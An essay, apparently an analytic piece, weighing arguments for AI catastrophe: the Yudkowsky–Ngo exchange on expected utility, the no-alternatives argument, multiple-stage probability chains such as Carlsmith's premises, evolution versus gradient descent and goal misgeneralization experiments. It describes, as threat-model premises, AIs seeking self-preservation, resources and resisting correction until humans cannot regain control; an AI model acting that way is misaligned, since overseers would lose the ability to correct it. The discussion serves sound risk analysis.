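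For example, suppose that turning A into B uses up a unit of energy E, and that turning B into A uses none. If the cell runs the first reaction, the values must satisfy v(A) + v(E) ≤ v(B). If it also runs the reverse reaction, then v(B) ≤ v(A). Together these imply v(E) ≤ 0, so energy would be worthless to the cell. The prediction is obvious for two reactions but much less so for hundreds, which one set of values must fit all at once. Wentworth had not seen any experimental results on this. He also sketched a prediction that the value of a stored resource such as fat should be a weighted sum of its values in the environments the organism might face next.

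Wentworth added that if the prediction failed, the cell was probably spending resources on something useful that biologists hadn't yet understood. Another commenter objected that a failure would then not count against the theory. Wentworth replied that biologists could look for the hidden use, and that finding none would count heavily against the theory. Astronomers treated the unexpected orbits of Uranus and Mercury this way. The reply is good as long as someone decides beforehand how thorough the search has to be. Otherwise, a supporter can always ask for more searching.

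A bigger problem is that a successful prediction would show little about AI. Natural selection removes bacteria that waste energy, so a biologist who had never heard of expected utility might predict much the same thing. Using sugar efficiently also doesn't make a cell plan ahead or resist correction. The argument would still need a premise connecting efficient cells to AIs with long-term goals.

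Another commenter suggested counting the successes of reinforcement learning as evidence, such as the programs DeepMind trained to play Atari games. Reinforcement learning relies on an equation that makes expected utilities consistent from one step to the next. Ngo found the example helpful but wanted to think more about how far it supported Yudkowsky. The example shows that engineers can use the theory to train a system towards a score they have chosen, but not whether the trained system then has goals of its own.

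Ngo was happy for Yudkowsky to trust his own intuitions, but he wanted to know what outsiders should believe if they don't have time to absorb and check them. Other people have grand theories linking AI to capitalism or to symbolic logic. If AI killed everyone, a supporter of the capitalist theory could call it one more example of capitalism becoming more destructive. Ngo kept asking for advance predictions because they give outsiders a way to choose between such theories.

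### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science distinguish predicting a fact from *accommodating* it, which means building a theory to fit a fact already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate over their relative weight to the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes should impress only the ignorant. Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought a hypothesis proposed before anyone sees the data is more credible because people usually have some independent reason for proposing it.

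Patrick Maher uses the example of a coin to argue for the value of prediction. One person watches 99 flips, records the apparently random results, and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before anyone flips the coin, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the 100th flip. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so this person is far more likely to have some reliable method.

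In Marc Lange's version of the example, the 99 results strictly alternate between tails and heads, and the two people seem about equally trustworthy because anyone can see the pattern. Yudkowsky in effect claims that expected utility theory is like this alternating sequence, so simple that it doesn't matter who noticed the fit or when. Ngo worries that people are poor judges of whether a theory is that simple. The philosopher Peter Lipton similarly worried that scientists who adjust a theory to fit awkward data may find the result more natural than their colleagues do.

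How simple the theory is depends on how much freedom its users have. The Akaike criterion, a statistical measure, scores a model by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for each adjustable number. If a theorist can choose an agent's utilities after watching it, *any* behaviour maximises expected utility, because the theorist can give a utility of 1 to doing exactly that and 0 to everything else. The theory then gets no support from fitting what people do. For example, Ngo mentioned an agent that turns down money out of honour, and a theorist could accommodate this by adding honour to what the agent values.

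The theory becomes informative when someone restricts the utilities in advance, as Wentworth did by attaching them to chemicals. Yudkowsky's forecast also depends on a restriction, namely that capable AIs care about what happens in the world long after their current task. Researchers can look for signs of that in present systems.

Facts that were already known can still support a theory if it wasn't built to fit them. Astronomers knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, but he did not use it to build general relativity, so many philosophers count it in the theory's favour. Expected utility theory gets less of this kind of support, because its inventors were thinking about human choices from the start and experiments since the 1950s have found that people systematically break its exact rules.

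### When nobody has found a rival

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, describe another way for an untested theory to gain support. If scientists have searched hard for a rival theory that fits the known facts and found none, there are probably few rivals to find. The theory they have is then more likely to be adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. The proof makes five assumptions:

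1. Once someone knows how many rivals exist, learning that scientists haven't found one tells them nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The number of rivals is independent of how hard the problem is.
3. More rivals never make a failed search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
4. More rivals never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
5. For at least two possible numbers of rivals, the smaller number makes both a failed search and an adequate theory strictly more likely.

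A failed search for rivals therefore raises the probability of the theory, but the theorem doesn't determine by how much. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a theory has no rivals and an 80% chance that it has many. Suppose also that it has a 90% chance of being adequate if it has no rivals and a 10% chance if it has many, so its overall chance is 26%. If many rivals exist and searchers would have a 30% chance of finding none of them, a failed search raises the theory's chance of being adequate from 26% to 46%. If the problem is so hard that they would have a 90% chance of finding none, it rises only to 27%.

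*On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019), apparently by Tushar Menon, objected that the theorem cannot guarantee more than negligible support. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the starting probabilities needed for significant support are plausible in a successful field of research. Physicists' trust in the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles mass, is a good example. For decades they had no direct evidence of it, but they had found no alternative and their field had an excellent record. They trusted the general mechanism but no particular version of it, and in 2012 they found the Higgs particle.

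Theories of AI catastrophe do not meet these conditions. The argument requires that people have looked for rival theories and failed to find any, but they have found some, including the view that developers will keep finding and fixing faults, and these fit present observations about as well as theories of catastrophe do. Narrowing the argument to the claim that no other worked-out theory describes what very capable agents will be like does not solve the problem, because nobody has searched very hard for one. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that critics make their case mostly in the media, and that hardly any scholarly work develops the sceptical position systematically.

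The problem is also hard, and its difficulty may be related to the number of rival theories, since a complicated subject may leave room for more of them. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, draws attention to the assumption that the two are independent and proves a more general version of the theorem. Dawid and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure the argument's strength in philosophy, where theories have no history of empirical tests. Research on AI catastrophe is in a similar position, apart from some predictions with mixed results. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument* raises the more basic objection that the proof cannot convince anyone who doesn't already accept that theories can gain support without empirical evidence.

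### Six steps at 80%

An argument can be weak even if every step in it looks strong. If six steps each have a probability of 80%, given the earlier ones, the conclusion has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. David Hume warned in the eighteenth century against basing practical decisions on too long a chain of consequences, because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning.

Yudkowsky thinks people often misuse this kind of multiplication, and he calls the mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. One of his examples was the blogger jefftk's calculation of the odds that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, will work. Part of the complaint, as jefftk summarises it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted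 to list more.

The multiplication is correct if each probability takes the earlier steps into account, but people often forget to do this. Suppose that all six steps depend on one unknown fact, such as whether AI training tends to produce long-term goals. If it does, each step has a 96% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 64% chance. If both possibilities are equally likely, each step on its own still has an 80% chance. But the chance that all six are true is the average of 0.96⁶ and 0.64⁶, which is 43%. Someone who updated correctly would have given the sixth step a 92% chance, because the first five being true is strong evidence that training does tend to produce long-term goals.

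The other common mistake is to treat an optional step as necessary. Swoboda and colleagues lay out the usual argument for catastrophe roughly as follows:

1. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI to do.
2. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to preserve itself and gain resources.
3. AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans.
4. It resists attempts to correct it.
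5. Humans cannot regain control.

If each of the five steps has a probability of 80%, the probability that all five hold is 33%. But step 4 follows almost directly from step 2, so suppose its probability is 97%. Suppose also that step 3 is widened beyond AI improving itself to include other routes, since human researchers could make AI far more intelligent than humans, and that its probability is then 90%. The total rises to 45%.

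Arguments with many alternative routes can go wrong in the opposite direction, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. Ten independent routes to disaster at 10% each give a 65% chance of disaster. If all ten depend on the same rare condition, the chance could be as low as 10%.

In 2021, Carlsmith gave the six premises of his argument for AI catastrophe probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He explicitly made each probability conditional on the earlier premises, so multiplying them does not assume that the premises are independent. But his third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive, may not be necessary. Even if safe systems were only slightly harder to build, careless developers might deploy dangerous ones.

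The result is also very sensitive to small errors in the same direction. Raising the probability of every premise by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 13%, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people could say whether a premise like these deserves 40% or 50%, so the 5% is better read as a range from one or two percent to the low teens.

Splitting up the argument makes it easier to see what present evidence can change. Carlsmith's first two premises were that sufficiently capable AI becomes possible by 2070 and that people have strong incentives to build it. After the progress of 2026, someone might reasonably regard both as nearly certain. If they keep his other four probabilities, they should put the risk at about 10%, even though they have learned nothing about whether AIs will seek power.

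### Evolution and gradient descent

The argument from evolution backs the premise that most needs support, that training will give AIs motives their developers didn't intend. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to make AIs pursue substitutes for what developers wanted, like the human taste for sweetness. Once an AI has new options, they expect that pursuing those substitutes will no longer produce what the developers wanted.

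Barnett and colleagues object that evolution acts only on genes, whereas gradient descent adjusts a network directly. They liken evolution to training a learning procedure that then trains a network by itself, so it would be unsurprising if that network had quirks that are hard to foresee. They think gradient descent is more like learning within one human brain, and that you do get what you train for. For example, someone who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will almost certainly think so too.

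This is a strong objection to treating evolution as a sample of what AI training will do, but Yudkowsky and Soares could accept it and still defend the premise. Gradient descent can change every number in a network, but it calculates those changes from the network's outputs. If two sets of motives produce the same outputs throughout training, gradient descent has no direct way to favour the one developers want, so precise control over the numbers does not amount to precise control over the motives.

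The lending example is also less reassuring than it looks. Christian Europe condemned interest for centuries, but as trade grew, merchants raised with this rule devised contracts that earned much the same profit under other names. Their upbringing predicted what they would say about lending better than it predicted what they would do when a profitable new option appeared.

Barnett and colleagues could answer that models learn from such varied data that few unintended motives would fit all of it. The two sides disagree about this, but researchers can test it without building a superintelligence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites 2022 work by Langosco and colleagues on models that learn unintended motives. In one experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin,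 the agent often ran past it to the end. It did better if they had moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

This result partly supports each side. The agent learned an unintended aim when its training gave it no way to tell that aim from the intended one, but a little variety in the training greatly reduced the problem. A more informative experiment would train several large models on the same data from different random starting points, then compare them in situations that the training never covered. If they all behaved as their developers intended, that would support Barnett and colleagues. If they behaved well in training but differed widely in the new situations, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

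Such results would change the probability of the conclusion in proportion to that of the premise. If they raised Carlsmith's third premise from 40% to 80% and left the others unchanged, his 5% estimate would become 10%. If they lowered it to 10%, the estimate would fall to 1.3%. Experiments on present models can provide much less evidence about his fifth premise, that the problem grows until humanity permanently loses power.

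### How often persuasive arguments are wrong

Someone who can't find a flaw in an argument still has to decide how far to trust it. One way is to treat the argument's persuasiveness as an observation, with its own Bayes factor:

P(an argument this persuasive exists | the conclusion is true) / P(an argument this persuasive exists | the conclusion is false).

Suppose a true conclusion of this kind would have such an argument 90% of the time, and a false one 30% of the time. Finding the argument then multiplies the odds that the conclusion is true by 3, which raises a prior of 20% to 43%. If clever people have spent years looking for arguments on that side, a false conclusion might have one 60% of the time. The odds are then multiplied by only 1.5, and the 20% rises to 27%.

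High confidence requires a much larger factor. Going from 20% to 99% on arguments alone means multiplying the odds by about 400. Even if every true conclusion had an argument this good, at most about one false conclusion in 400 could have one.

The history of philosophy suggests that false conclusions often have persuasive arguments. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the second box. When Robert Nozick introduced the problem to philosophers in 1969, he reported that almost everyone found the answer obvious but that people divided almost evenly over what it was. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% would take both boxes and 31% only the closed one. Each side has an argument that many experts find convincing, and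 at least one of those arguments has a false conclusion. Philosophers have even disagreed since Whewell and Mill about whether evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory was built to fit it.

This record probably exaggerates the problem. Once people settle a philosophical question, it often becomes part of mathematics or science, which leaves philosophy with the questions on which good arguments failed to produce agreement. Mathematicians also rely on long arguments without experiments, because they can check every step. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis has millions of lines, but proof checkers have verified every step, so nobody worries that small chances of error at each step will accumulate. Arguments about AI catastrophe can't be checked this way, because they use terms such as "goal" and "intelligence" that nobody has defined precisely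 enough.

Checking by opponents is the nearest substitute for tests. A persuasive argument for a false conclusion is less likely to survive if capable critics spend a long time trying to break it, so an argument that survives deserves a larger Bayes factor. AI safety has had little of this checking so far. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though with so small a sample the margin of error allows a true share of up to 28%. Swoboda and colleagues describe a shortage of rigorous sceptical work, so the arguments against catastrophe have had even less scrutiny and shouldn't get a large Bayes factor either.
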